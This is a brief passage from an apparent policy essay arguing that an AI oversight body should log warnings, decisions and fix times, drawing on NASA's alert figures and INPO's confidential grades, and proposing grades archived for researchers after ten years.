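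The institution should also record who received each warning, what they decided and how long a fix took. NASA's figures on replies to its alerts are among the most informative in aviation because they show where warnings stop having an effect. INPO's grades could have been just as valuable, but they remain secret. An AI body could keep its grades confidential at first and deposit them in an archive that opens to researchers after ten years.
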